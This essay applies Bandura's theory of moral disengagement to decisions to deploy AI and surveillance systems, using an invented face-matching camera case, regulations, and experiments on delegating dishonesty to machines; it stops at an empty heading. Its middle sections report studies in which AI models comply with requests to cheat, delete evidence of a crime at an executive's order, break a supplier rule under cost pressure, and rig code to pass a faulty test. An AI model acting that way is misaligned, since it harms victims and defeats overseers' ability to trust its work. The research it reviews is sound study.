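# Moral disengagement in decisions to deploy AI and surveillance systems

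## What is moral disengagement, and who decides that an AI system is deployed?

Moral disengagement is psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards, do harm, and still think well of themselves. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), Bandura used the idea mainly to explain massacres, terrorism and executions, but also the ordinary business of selling cigarettes and guns. People who release, sell or use AI and surveillance systems sometimes harm others too, and most of them would consider themselves decent people.

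An invented example illustrates the theory. A company called Ardley sells door cameras with face-matching software. A city housing authority wants the cameras to spot people it has barred from its twelve buildings. Before release, Ardley's engineers find that at night the software wrongly matches about one visitor in 200 to a face on the barred list. The buildings get about 3,000 visitors a night, so guards would wrongly stop about fifteen people a night. The authority reviews a tenant's lease after three alerts against their flat in a month. A repair would take three months, but the $4 million contract lapses in two weeks. Ardley's chief executive, who has told her staff more than once that nobody should lose a home over a software error, approves the release.

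### How people switch off their own standards

On Bandura's account, people watch what they do, compare it with their standards and circumstances, and then approve of themselves or reproach themselves. The guilt or self-reproach that a person expects from breaking their own standards is a self-sanction. It can restrain people before they act. The chief executive would normally hesitate because she knows how she would feel about a family with an eviction letter. But self-sanctions work only when something activates them, and people have many ways of keeping them inactive. Moral disengagement is reinterpreting harmful conduct, or one's part in it, so that one's own moral standards no longer restrain it. The standards themselves don't change, so Ardley's chief executive can still sincerely believe what she told her staff. Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*,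 a review of Bandura's later book on the subject, quote his phrase for this, the "selective suspension of morality".

The theory therefore traces harm to people disengaging from their principles, not to bad people or weak principles. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura (2002) reported that adolescents who differ widely in delinquency do not differ in their abstract moral values, only in how easily they disengage from them. That finding came from an unpublished manuscript, so it is weak support.

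An experiment that Bandura ran with two colleagues in 1975 is stronger evidence. They put people in charge of a group of problem solvers and let them punish poor performance with electric shocks, though nobody actually received a shock. Some supervisors chose the strength of the shocks alone and others chose it as a group. Some heard the problem solvers described in humane terms, some in neutral terms, and some as if they were animals. Supervisors punished harder when they shared the responsibility and when the description was degrading, and the two together raised the punishment steeply. Supervisors who were personally responsible for people described in humane terms rejected the punishments and rarely made excuses for them. The experiment is good evidence that such conditions can change conduct, but it doesn't show how often they do so inside a company, because the supervisors had no product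 to ship and the apparent harm was immediate and physical.

### Eight mechanisms at four points

Bandura groups the eight mechanisms of moral disengagement by whether they change how a person sees the act, their own part in it, its outcome, or its victim. Ardley's managers could use all eight in one meeting.

Three mechanisms of moral disengagement change how a harmful act looks. Moral justification presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose. "These cameras keep dealers away from children," says the head of product, which may be true. Advantageous comparison makes an act look acceptable by comparing it with something worse, as in "The guards used to stop anyone whose face they didn't like." Euphemistic labeling describes a harmful act in words that hide, for example, the harm or the person who does it. At Ardley, a wrongful stop is called "a courtesy verification", which hides the harm,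 while "an alert was generated" would hide the person. Bandura rates these three mechanisms as the most powerful because they can make people proud of the work as well as remove their guilt.

Two more mechanisms minimize the person's own role. Displacement of responsibility means treating someone or something else, such as a superior, a customer or the law, as responsible for what one does. The head of sales does this when he or she says, "The authority decides who gets a letter. We just send an alert." Bandura's standard evidence is Stanley Milgram's obedience research, in which an experimenter ordered people to give increasingly severe shocks and told them that he took full responsibility. A manager who attributes the decision to the machine itself ("the system matched her") is displacing responsibility onto the algorithm.

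Diffusion of responsibility spreads a decision over so many people or steps that nobody feels answerable for it, as when someone says, "Legal, security and product all signed off." Much of this happens without planning, because the work is divided up. Bandura describes a prison guard who took part in 126 executions by gas and whose whole task was to strap the prisoner's legs to the chair. "I never pulled the trigger," the guard said. At first he thought about the executions after he got home, but eventually they became just another job. Bandura considers this gradual change typical. People begin with something that causes them tolerable discomfort, the discomfort fades with repetition, and they move on to worse. Ardley would probably spend less time discussing a second contract.

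People disengage from outcomes by ignoring or distorting the consequences of their actions. "It's right 99.5 percent of the time, and nobody in the pilot complained," says the head of product. Both claims may be accurate, but a 0.5 percent error rate means fifteen wrongful stops a night, and Ardley gave tenants no number to call during the pilot. Bandura notes that Milgram's participants obeyed less as the victim's suffering became easier to see and hear. Ardley's staff work in an office across town, where they see a chart of alerts rather than the people being stopped.

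The remaining two mechanisms concern the victim. Dehumanization strips people of human qualities, though in an office the language is rarely as savage as in Bandura's wartime examples. An analyst says of residents' relatives, "Most of those are just repeat hits." Attribution of blame treats victims as the cause of their own trouble: "If tenants chose their guests better, they'd have nothing to worry about." Bandura adds that people who are blamed convincingly enough may come to believe they are at fault.

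### Who the deployer is

A deployer, in the broad sense used here, is a person or organization that decides that an AI system will be released, sold or used on people. Ardley and the housing authority are both deployers in this sense.

Lawmakers use the word more narrowly. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces part of the EU's AI Act, defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. In Europe, the housing authority would be the deployer and Ardley the provider. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, left both definitions unchanged.

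Yesiltuna (2026), who has studied the translation of "deployer", reports that the Commission first proposed "user" for the Act and the European Parliament replaced it. The Spanish version uses *responsable del despliegue*, "the one responsible for deployment", which makes responsibility harder to deny than "user" does.

Colorado makes a similar distinction between deployers and developers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a deployer as a person doing business in the state who deploys automated technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as housing, jobs, loans or health care. Developers are those who develop, sell or license the technology. The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower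 Statute* (2026).

Deployment is a chain of decisions, usually about building, testing, approving, selling, configuring, using and reviewing a system. Ardley's engineers build the software, and its testers measure the error rate at night. The chief executive approves the release. Sales staff sell the system and describe what it can do. The authority's technicians configure it, which includes choosing how close a match must be before an alert goes out, a setting that can greatly change the number of wrongful stops. Guards use the system at the door, and someone at the authority may later review the alerts. Bandura, relying on an experiment by Kilham and Mann, argues that disengagement comes most easily to intermediaries, who neither take the decision nor face the person it hurts. In this chain, the intermediaries are the sales staff and the technicians.

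Approval is more formal at the large AI companies, though it can still take some work to find out who makes the final decision. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that evaluates models and, according to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, reports to the company's leadership and a committee of the board. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove the leadership's ability to override the group. If the leadership can override the group, it makes the final decision. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 rules required the chief executive, a designated Responsible Scaling Officer and the board to sign off on a report once a model crossed a capability threshold.

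The steps toward deployment do not always come in the textbook order. The Future of Life Institute asks OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before its staff use a model widely "rather than after", so use can begin before the review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes monitoring after release among the sources for risk assessment, along with model evaluations and outside experts, so what a company learns from one release can inform the approval of the next.

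### Ignorance, disagreement and self-interest

A harmful decision is not by itself evidence of moral disengagement. If the testers' report had never reached Ardley's chief executive, she would have had no reason to reproach herself, and so no self-reproach to switch off. Her ignorance might show negligence, which is a different failing.

However, people can arrange to be ignorant. Bandura describes officials who avoid asking obvious questions so that they won't learn what they would rather not know. He quotes an American secretary of state telling an adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, "Just tell me what I need to know." He also discusses an arms dealer named Terpil, who said of how his customers used his weapons, "I don't ever want to know that." If Ardley's chief executive asked her staff to leave the night figures out of her briefing, her ignorance counts as disregard of consequences.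 An investigator would want to know who decided what went into the briefing and whether she had reason to suspect that something was missing.

Honest disagreement is harder to distinguish from moral disengagement because people can express both in the same words. The chief executive may have weighed fifteen wrongful stops a night against the break-ins the cameras would prevent and concluded that the cameras were justified. She may be wrong without having disengaged from anything. Any theory that lets an observer treat the other side's moral reasons as excuses is open to abuse, and Bandura's is most open to it in its account of moral justification. A justification is a rationalization if it eases the speaker's conscience but did not guide the decision. If preventing break-ins did guide the chief executive, she would want to see the break-in figures and would reconsider if they turned out to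 be flat. If she first mentions break-ins after the contract is signed and never asks for the figures, her argument starts to look like a rationalization, though people can also have good reasons that they don't bother to check.

People may also deploy a system out of plain self-interest, without moral disengagement. A chief executive who thinks the release is wrong but signs because she wants the $4 million has knowingly broken her own standards. One who never cared about tenants had no standard to disengage from. Either may simply be lying when she offers excuses in public. But profit and disengagement often go together, because money supplies the motive and disengagement lets a person take it without losing self-respect. Bandura's cases from the tobacco and gun industries combine the two. A commercial motive therefore does not show whether someone disengaged, and one such excuse does not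 show a lasting habit of making them.

### What the evidence can show

A writer who invents a case can decide what the chief executive felt, but the only evidence about a real company is documents and testimony, which come in three grades.

A public statement, such as a promise on Ardley's website to "keep families safe", is evidence that the company offers customers a moral justification, but not that concern for safety influenced anyone in the meeting. Internal records, such as emails or minutes, show what people told each other. They usually come closer to the decision, although employees also write to please their superiors, and some write with a future lawsuit in mind. A finding by a court or an official inquiry shows what was established after someone with the authority to do so tested the evidence, for example that the chief executive opened the test report nine days before she approved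 the release. An allegation in a lawsuit is not a finding of this kind, and a settlement usually isn't either.

None of these shows directly what someone felt. This gap matters more for moral disengagement than for most theories, because a self-sanction is a feeling, and disengagement is the absence of a feeling that would otherwise have been there. Bandura also warns investigators that they are more likely to find arrangements of "foggy nonresponsibility" than a written order. He is probably right about many organizations, but if a damaging memo and a missing memo both support the theory, nothing in the files could count against it. A clean record should instead be treated as weak evidence of innocence.

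With Ardley's test report, the minutes of the meeting and the chief executive's signature, a court could find that she knew the error rate and approved the release. The minutes would also show that her head of sales said the authority was responsible for what followed, which fits displacement of responsibility. But the court could only infer whether the chief executive believed this, or needed to believe it to approve the release.

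## Do people behave worse when a machine acts for them?

A court can't rerun Ardley's approval meeting with different instructions to see whether the chief executive decides differently, but experimenters can do something similar with volunteers. They give people a chance to earn a little extra money by cheating, have some act for themselves and others hand the task to a machine, and count how many cheat in each group. Because participants are assigned to groups at random, a large gap between the groups comes from the arrangement rather than the people in it.

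Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments of this kind for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. More than 8,000 people took part, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

### Ten rolls of a die

Each participant watched ten rolls of a die on a screen, reported the results, and was paid one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Participants could gain only 25 cents by lying, but other researchers have found that cheating in this task goes along with dodging fares, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

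In the first experiment, 597 Americans each used one of four ways of reporting.

| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| Training data | Picked one of three example records for the machine to learn from: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | about 50% |
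| Goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The margins of error around these four figures do not overlap. In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to use the machine. About half used it, whichever method the researchers offered, and they were about as dishonest as participants in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues had expected the training data and the dial to attract more people. Many participants still took advantage of these vaguer methods to be dishonest.

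The fall in honesty with explicit rules was also unexpected, because a participant who wanted to cheat had to enter something like "when the die shows 1, report 6", which is as plain a lie as telling it in person. A quarter of participants did so, compared with one in twenty who lied when they reported the rolls themselves.

The figure for the dial may overstate cheating, because it counts anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy. Some of those people may have meant only that they would like to do well. The main findings held when the researchers tried other labels on the dial and when they measured the numbers the machine would actually report. But the experimenters had put "maximize profit" on the dial, which some participants probably took as permission to cheat, and people who reported in person saw no such option.

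### Plausible deniability

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability, which means a person can believably deny having known of a wrong or intended it because nothing they said or did amounts to ordering it. They can make this denial to other people, such as a boss or a judge, or to themselves. Someone who types "when the die shows 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie, but someone who turns a dial toward profit has only expressed a wish, even if the machine then misreports the roll.

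People can keep this kind of deniability even when they can foresee the result. The example records showed ten rolls but only five reports, to imitate programmers who look at part of their data. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine trained on each record would do, most answered correctly. So the participants who picked the all-sixes record could probably foresee what the machine would do, but they avoided spelling it out.

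This looks a good deal like displacement of responsibility onto the algorithm, and Köbis and colleagues cite Bandura's work in support of that reading. But their clear evidence is about conduct. They also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, and could not clearly interpret the answers. According to Bandura's theory, people cheat more because self-sanctions such as guilt have weakened, and the study doesn't clearly show that this happened. The results would be the same if participants took the dial as permission, or thought that nobody would blame them for a dial setting.

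The vague methods matter for deployers because executives seldom write rules and instead set targets. Suppose Ardley's chief executive had to write the instruction herself: "Alert the guards to anyone who looks somewhat like a person on the list, and accept fifteen wrongful stops a night." She might well hesitate. The target "No missed matches by March" could lead to the same software setting without her ever mentioning a wrongful stop. The dial is more like this target than the table of rules is, since both specify a result and leave the method to someone else. However, an engineer, unlike the machine, can come back and ask what she meant.

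The Max Planck Institute's commercial parallels include a rental pricing tool that allegedly fixed prices unlawfully. Its sellers had promised landlords that it was "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The institute says that probably nobody explicitly told such systems to cheat. That is a reasonable guess, but the summary cites no internal instructions to confirm it.

Delegating to a machine can also weaken deniability because, as Köbis and colleagues note, it may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A dial setting or a typed prompt can stay in a log for years, unlike a spoken hint to a subordinate. How well a vague instruction protects the people who give it probably depends on whether anyone keeps the log and whether they expect someone to read it.

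### Asking a machine and asking a person

The first two experiments compared using a machine with using no helper, and no participants used the dial with a human assistant. The dial's vagueness may therefore have caused most of the increase in cheating, and participants might have cheated as much if they had used the same dial to instruct a person.

A third study came closer to testing this. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. Participants said that about a quarter of their own instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They did not reliably ask the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the human. Independent raters who didn't know which agent an instruction was for saw no difference either.

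The researchers then repeated the study with a tax game, in which cheating had an identifiable victim. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to report their income, and a 35 percent tax on the amount declared went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended the machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and the human agent to declare 85 percent. The gap is small but statistically significant, and two points of undeclared income would be a lot of money to a real tax authority.

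Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, says in the institute's summary that AI "creates a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". The comparison between people who delegated and people who reported in person supports this claim. She also says that people may ask machines to do things they would not ask other humans to do, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

The evidence is less thin when people choose an agent instead of instructing one. In a supplementary study, participants looked at agents' past die-roll reports and picked one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Buying software is more like choosing an agent than instructing one. A housing authority can compare vendors on "barred visitors caught" and never ask about wrongful stops,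 all without giving anyone an improper instruction.

### Who carries out the instruction

Human agents often did not follow instructions to cheat. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them up to 50 cents for reporting what the instruction's writer wanted. When the instruction asked for full cheating, 42 percent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4. In the tax game, the figures were 26 and 61 percent.

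In the working-paper version of the tax game study, Köbis and colleagues report that humans and the machine declared the whole income equally often, in 35 percent of cases. The humans more often declared part of the income (39 percent), while the machine, when it did not declare everything, usually declared none. The humans' reluctance to cheat therefore took the form of partial compliance as much as refusal.

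Dishonest instructions are less likely to be fully carried out when they have to pass through other people, so a company that replaces them with software may lose a check on dishonesty without anyone having decided to remove it. Köbis and colleagues tested whether warnings could restore that check in GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Without a warning, Llama complied with 79 percent of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the other three models with 98 percent. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little except with GPT-4. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

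Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and much newer ones have replaced them. More recent tests use other tasks and have no human agents for comparison, so they can't show whether the 42-to-93 gap still holds. They show that compliance now varies widely between models.

Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, placed 16 models in an invented trading firm and told them to obey the chief executive and protect profits. Each model read messages implying that the chief executive had badly hurt an employee who had found evidence of fraud. The chief executive then told the model to delete the employee's messages. The models deleted them in 105 of 160 runs, ten per model. GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large did so every time. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never deleted anything, although it had gone along with nearly every request to cheat at dice,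 so a model's willingness to lie for a few cents does not reliably predict how it will respond to a violent crime.

One passage of Grok 3's written reasoning justified the deletion on the grounds that the chief executive "holds full responsibility". Milgram's experimenter similarly assured participants that he was responsible. The passage resembles displacement of responsibility, but the theory describes how such an excuse relieves a person's conscience, and a transcript is not evidence that the model has a conscience.

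Ordinary business pressure can also lead AI agents to break rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant under a state rule requiring suppliers with an environmental certificate. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much, and compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent depending on the model. Most models followed the rule every time when the prompt stated it as a command and mentioned no penalty. Adding a small fine and unlikely audits reduced Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100 to 34 percent, apparently because the fine made a violation a business expense rather than something forbidden. A manager's request to save money also led to violations. In 96 percent of violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking, so a manager using such an assistant could usually find a record of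 the breach.

Cheating rates change even faster between model versions in coding tests, where nobody asks the model to cheat. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on a programming task with a faulty test and counted how often each one rigged its code to pass. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, did so in every episode, and GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September, did so in none. The June version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80 percent of episodes, while Sonnet 5.5 never did. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a smaller, similar test in which two Claude models never cheated in 240 episodes, while three models from other companies cheated in 65 to 86 percent of theirs.

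Deployers can therefore now find out beforehand whether software will resist a bad instruction, and choose accordingly. An executive who picks a compliant model after seeing such figures can hardly use the excuse later that machines just do what they're told.

### Does the machine absorb the blame?

After the airline Air Berlin collapsed in 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose, and the company blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. He was stating what ought to be so. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, set out to test whether it is. (What courts make of the excuse is a legal question and a separate one.)

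In one experiment, 149 people in a laboratory at a German university each solved logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. The agent was either another person in the room or an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people did. The participants whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the decider's earnings by up to €4, naming an amount for each possible case.

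When the answer was right, delegating made no significant difference to the reward. When it was wrong, people gave deciders who had relied on their own work about €0.85 on average, and those who had delegated to the machine about €1.30. Delegating to a human brought no such benefit (€0.83 against €0.73).

Feier and colleagues describe this as deciders ridding themselves of guilt, but they measured what other people paid and did not ask the deciders how they felt. The result is also fragile, because the machine difference only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers tested for a gap within each group but not whether one gap was larger than the other. The experiment also involved no wrongdoing, since a decider who delegated a puzzle to an equally good solver had made a sensible choice that happened to fail.

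The deciders did not exploit the leniency. About 56 percent delegated to the machine and 46 percent to the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they doubted their own answers. Their behavior matters more than the leniency for explaining motive, because an excuse can't have guided a decision if the decider didn't expect the excuse to work.

Feier and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Strobel and Kirchkamp, that did ask about guilt. Players joined either another person or a machine in deciding how to divide money, and they felt about equally guilty and responsible in both cases. So neither experiment gives much reason to think that involving a machine eases guilt more than involving another person.

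### When the human takes more of it

More recent experiments point the other way. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people across four studies to imagine a bank employee who processes loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit then finds that the team has done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants were not told which of the two was at fault. They used a slider to divide the responsibility, with 100 meaning that it all belonged to the human employee.

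In every study, participants assigned the employee more responsibility when the partner was an AI, by 7 to roughly 14 points. This held when they imagined themselves as the employee, and for a filing error as well as for serious harm. The researchers attribute the shift to perceived autonomy. People saw the AI as bound by its instructions and role, which left the human as the one who could have acted differently. Autonomy ratings statistically accounted for a little under half of the shift, while ratings of how much of a mind the partner had accounted for none of it.

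The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and all four studies use the same bank. The audit was also imaginary, so participants lost nothing by responding graciously. Still, the shift appeared four times in the same direction, which makes it better supported than the leniency that Feier and colleagues found.

Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, tested whether people judge themselves by the same standard they apply to others. In three preregistered studies with 1,259 people, participants read about wrongs that involved both a human and an AI. In one, the human consults Delphi, an AI system that gives moral advice, then keeps $8 of $10 and gives a stranger $2. If Delphi had called the split ethical, participants judged themselves more leniently (−11.6) than another person who had done the same (−20.8), on a scale where −50 is the worst. If Delphi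 had called it unethical, they judged themselves more harshly than the other person.

In another of their stories, a Tesla hits a pedestrian after its owner has selected an "assertive" driving mode. Participants rated the car as more capable of acting and perceiving for itself when they imagined being the owner. Dong and Bocian interpret this as people shifting responsibility to the AI for their own wrongs but not for other people's. The difference is modest, 3.9 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale, and the rating measures responsibility only indirectly.

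### Reconciling the findings

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two teams made different comparisons. Dong and Bocian compared judgments of oneself with judgments of others, while Nyilasy and colleagues mainly compared an AI partner with a human one. Both effects appeared in the one study where Nyilasy and colleagues varied both factors. Out of 100 points of responsibility, participants gave themselves 56 when they worked with an AI and 45 when they worked with a colleague. They gave another employee, Jo, 64 with an AI and 55 with a colleague. Participants assigned themselves less responsibility than Jo with either partner, and they assigned both themselves and Jo more when the partner was an AI.

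The findings still conflict on one point. In that study, people favored themselves about as much with a colleague as with an AI. Dong and Bocian, who studied how people judge members of their own and the opposite gender, found favoritism only when an AI had approved the selfish act. The approval may explain the difference, because an AI that has declared an act ethical gives people an excuse that an AI working on the same loan file does not. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

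The leniency in *Hiding Behind Machines* may have a similar explanation. There the decider handed over the whole task, while the loan officer stayed involved and could question the AI. If that explains the difference, people would tend to blame the employee who works with a failed system rather than the executive who brought it in. That employee would be a moral crumple zone, a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Neither team showed this, because none of these experiments put an executive and an operator in the same story.

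People's judgments of responsibility also differ from how they punish. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people held selfish deciders less responsible when the deciders had received selfish advice, but punished them equally whether the advice came from an AI or a person. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reviews studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents, and concludes that it is not yet clear whether people generally hold AIs more or less responsible than humans.

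### From sixty cents to a product launch

The die-roll experiments have one advantage over any study of real companies because they assigned participants at random. Similar people cheated far more with a dial than in person, so the method of delegation changed what they did. A company's files don't allow that comparison, because nobody knows what the same executives would have approved with a different form.

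There is no reason to expect the effect to be the same size among executives, with only 15 percent acting honestly. Larger sums could tempt more people, but larger harms could also bring on stronger self-sanctions, and an executive has lawyers and colleagues who may object. Cheating at dice cost the experiment a few cents. The Red Cross lost money in the tax game, but no participant risked a stranger's home or liberty. Most participants were Americans recruited online, and those in *Hiding Behind Machines* were on average 23 years old. Companies promote people partly for their willingness to make decisions that hurt someone, so executives might be better at living with such decisions, or more practiced at weighing them.

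The clearest difference between the die-roll task and the decision facing Ardley's chief executive is that everyone in the task knew the right answer. If the die showed a 3, reporting a 6 was a lie. The chief executive has to weigh an error rate, a contract and some break-ins that the cameras may prevent, and reasonable people could disagree about what she should do. That uncertainty gives her more room than any participant had for both excuses and honest reasons, and the experiments don't show how to tell them apart.

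These experiments also leave out the organization. Each participant set one dial for one machine, once. An executive sets a target for a department, managers turn it into smaller targets for their staff, and the staff choose a threshold in the software. Each of them may be a little vague with the next. The experiments were too small in scope to show whether the deniability adds up along the chain, or whether someone in the middle would refuse, like the human agents who declined to cheat.

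The experiments suggest checking whether a company's records contain explicit orders or only targets. An order that spells out the harmful step shows that someone was willing to write it down. A target that names a result without limiting how to reach it is much weaker evidence of what its author intended, and most people in the experiments cheated when instructions took this form.

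## How is responsibility divided among the people who build, sell and use a system?

Suppose a family loses their home because of Ardley's cameras. The tenant's brother visits most evenings and looks a little like a man on the barred list. The software wrongly matches him three times in a month, the housing authority reviews the lease, and the family has to leave. The authority's lawyers had thought the three-alert rule was generous. They reasoned that if the software gets one visitor in 200 wrong, three errors in a row should happen about once in eight million times. But this holds only if the errors are independent, and face-matching software tends to make the same mistake about the same face. Ardley's engineers knew this, but nobody had told them about the lease rule.

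In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. He argued that when many officials contribute to a government policy in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. The problem comes from how people divide work, so an investigator would face it even if everyone involved felt very guilty. Diffusion of responsibility, by contrast, concerns how responsible the participants feel.

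### How the work gets divided

Since the 1970s, software engineers have deliberately divided the work on large programs into self-contained modules, each of which hides its inner workings so that others can use it without understanding them. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, describe how a power plant might get a camera system that detects people at its fence. Academics publish a method, programmers turn it into a free pretrained model, and a contractor trains the model further on site and connects it to the plant's equipment.

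The people who build, sell and use a system don't need to meet. This saves a lot of time, but it also means that knowledge about the system's errors can stay with people who have no use for it. One student told Widder and Nafus that he was building cancer-detection software from X-ray images but didn't know what the X-ray machine looked like, so he couldn't judge the limits of his data.

Contracts can divide responsibility in a similar way. Ardley's contract would probably make the authority responsible for decisions about tenants, and Ardley responsible for reaching a certain accuracy in a test. Both clauses are sensible, but neither makes anyone responsible for finding out how the software's errors affect tenants when the authority uses a three-alert rule.

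Approval chains are meant to catch such gaps, but they depend on the people who fill in the forms. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees had to explain on a privacy questionnaire how the company secured its data storage, which his team didn't know. Other teams gave the paperwork to contractors, one of whom wrote the first version of a model card, a document that describes a model's uses and limits. An executive who receives a complete set of forms may honestly believe that someone has looked into the matter.

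### Cause, duty and blame

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things, and people often answer a different question from the one they were asked. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate these meanings in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causation is the easiest to establish. On their test, an actor is a cause of an event if the actor's contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring it about. The eviction depended on the engineers' model, the sales team's contract, the technicians' threshold and the lawyers' rule, so all of these people helped to cause it, as did the software.

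A person's duty to prevent harm comes with their role. Porter and colleagues say that duties should be clear, suit the situation, be achievable with the support the person has, and not conflict with each other. Ardley's engineers had a duty to measure and report the errors, and they did. The lawyers should have asked how reliable an alert was before they let three alerts put a lease at risk. On this account, a machine can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because it can't choose to act otherwise. A manager who displaces responsibility onto the algorithm ("the system matched her") may therefore be naming a real cause, but the duty still belongs to people.

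Blame usually depends on what a person knew and could control. Ardley's chief executive knew the error rate and could have delayed the release, but she didn't know about the brother. Whether her ignorance excuses her depends on what she ought to have asked. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that people are responsible for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they didn't. For example, someone who throws a rock at another person's head is still to blame if they refuse to think about where it will land.

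Trusilo and Danks apply this standard to civilian AI that ends up in war. Their examples include a battlefield assistant that the defense contractor Palantir demonstrated using an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI. They think developers can reduce their responsibility by making such uses less likely. But they don't define "reasonably", and a dispute about a real release would often depend on what that word means. At Ardley, wrongful stops were easy to foresee. The repeated error about one man's face was harder to foresee, though the lawyers and engineers could probably have foreseen it with one phone call.

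These distinctions help in judging excuses, because people use different excuses to deny different things. People who say "We just send an alert" are denying that they caused the harm, and in Ardley's case that denial is false. People who say "That's another team's job" are denying a duty, which an investigator can check against job descriptions and contracts. People who say "I had no say" are denying that they had control, which is the hardest to check because a person's influence at work is only partly written down.

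### What the engineers say

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who work on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. Almost all acknowledged that AI can do harm, and almost all saw dealing with it as someone else's job. The interviewees believed that people closer to the final use have more control, because a finished product has fewer possible uses than a general tool.

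The interviewees furthest from the final use were the most likely to say that their technology was neutral. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer had turned the pipe into gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer in the middle of the chain, who built translation demos from other people's components, did not accept full responsibility for those components and said that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Closer to the final use, a technical lead at a company making virtual-reality services for defense clients was glad that program managers dealt with the customers, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

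Those interviews predate the boom in chatbots, but engineers were describing similar conditions four years later. For *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (2026), Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins interviewed AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from what interviewees say instead of testing a hypothesis. Their central category is "ethical awareness without ethical agency", meaning that the engineers knew and cared about the harms but couldn't change the outcome. Every participant's account supported it, regardless of experience, employer or specialism. One said that "all of the concerns are valid" and that "none of them get raised".

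Vlasceanu and colleagues name five barriers:

- Responsibility fragmentation, in which an engineer's place in the chain of software puts the people affected out of reach.
- Compliance displacement, in which tools and checkboxes replace ethical judgment.
- Incentive misalignment, in which leaders reward speed over rigor.
- Financial displacement, in which commercial pressure wears down people's ethical motivation over time.
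- Institutional skill mismatch, in which companies ask engineers to make ethical judgments without having trained them to do so.

Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude that more ethics training for engineers won't solve the problem. Vlasceanu says raising concerns "costs you professionally" at these organizations, in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026).

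However, the five barriers aren't all of the same kind. An engineer whose manager rewards only speed keeps the same values but has less room to act on them. An engineer whose motivation has worn down over the years has changed, in a way that resembles Bandura's account of people growing used to things that once troubled them. So financial displacement is at least as good an example of moral disengagement as of powerlessness. The evidence is also hard to take at face value, because "I care, but they won't let me" is a flattering thing to say about oneself. The team plans a larger survey, which could show how common this experience is but not whether the engineers are right about how little they could do.

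### The excuses

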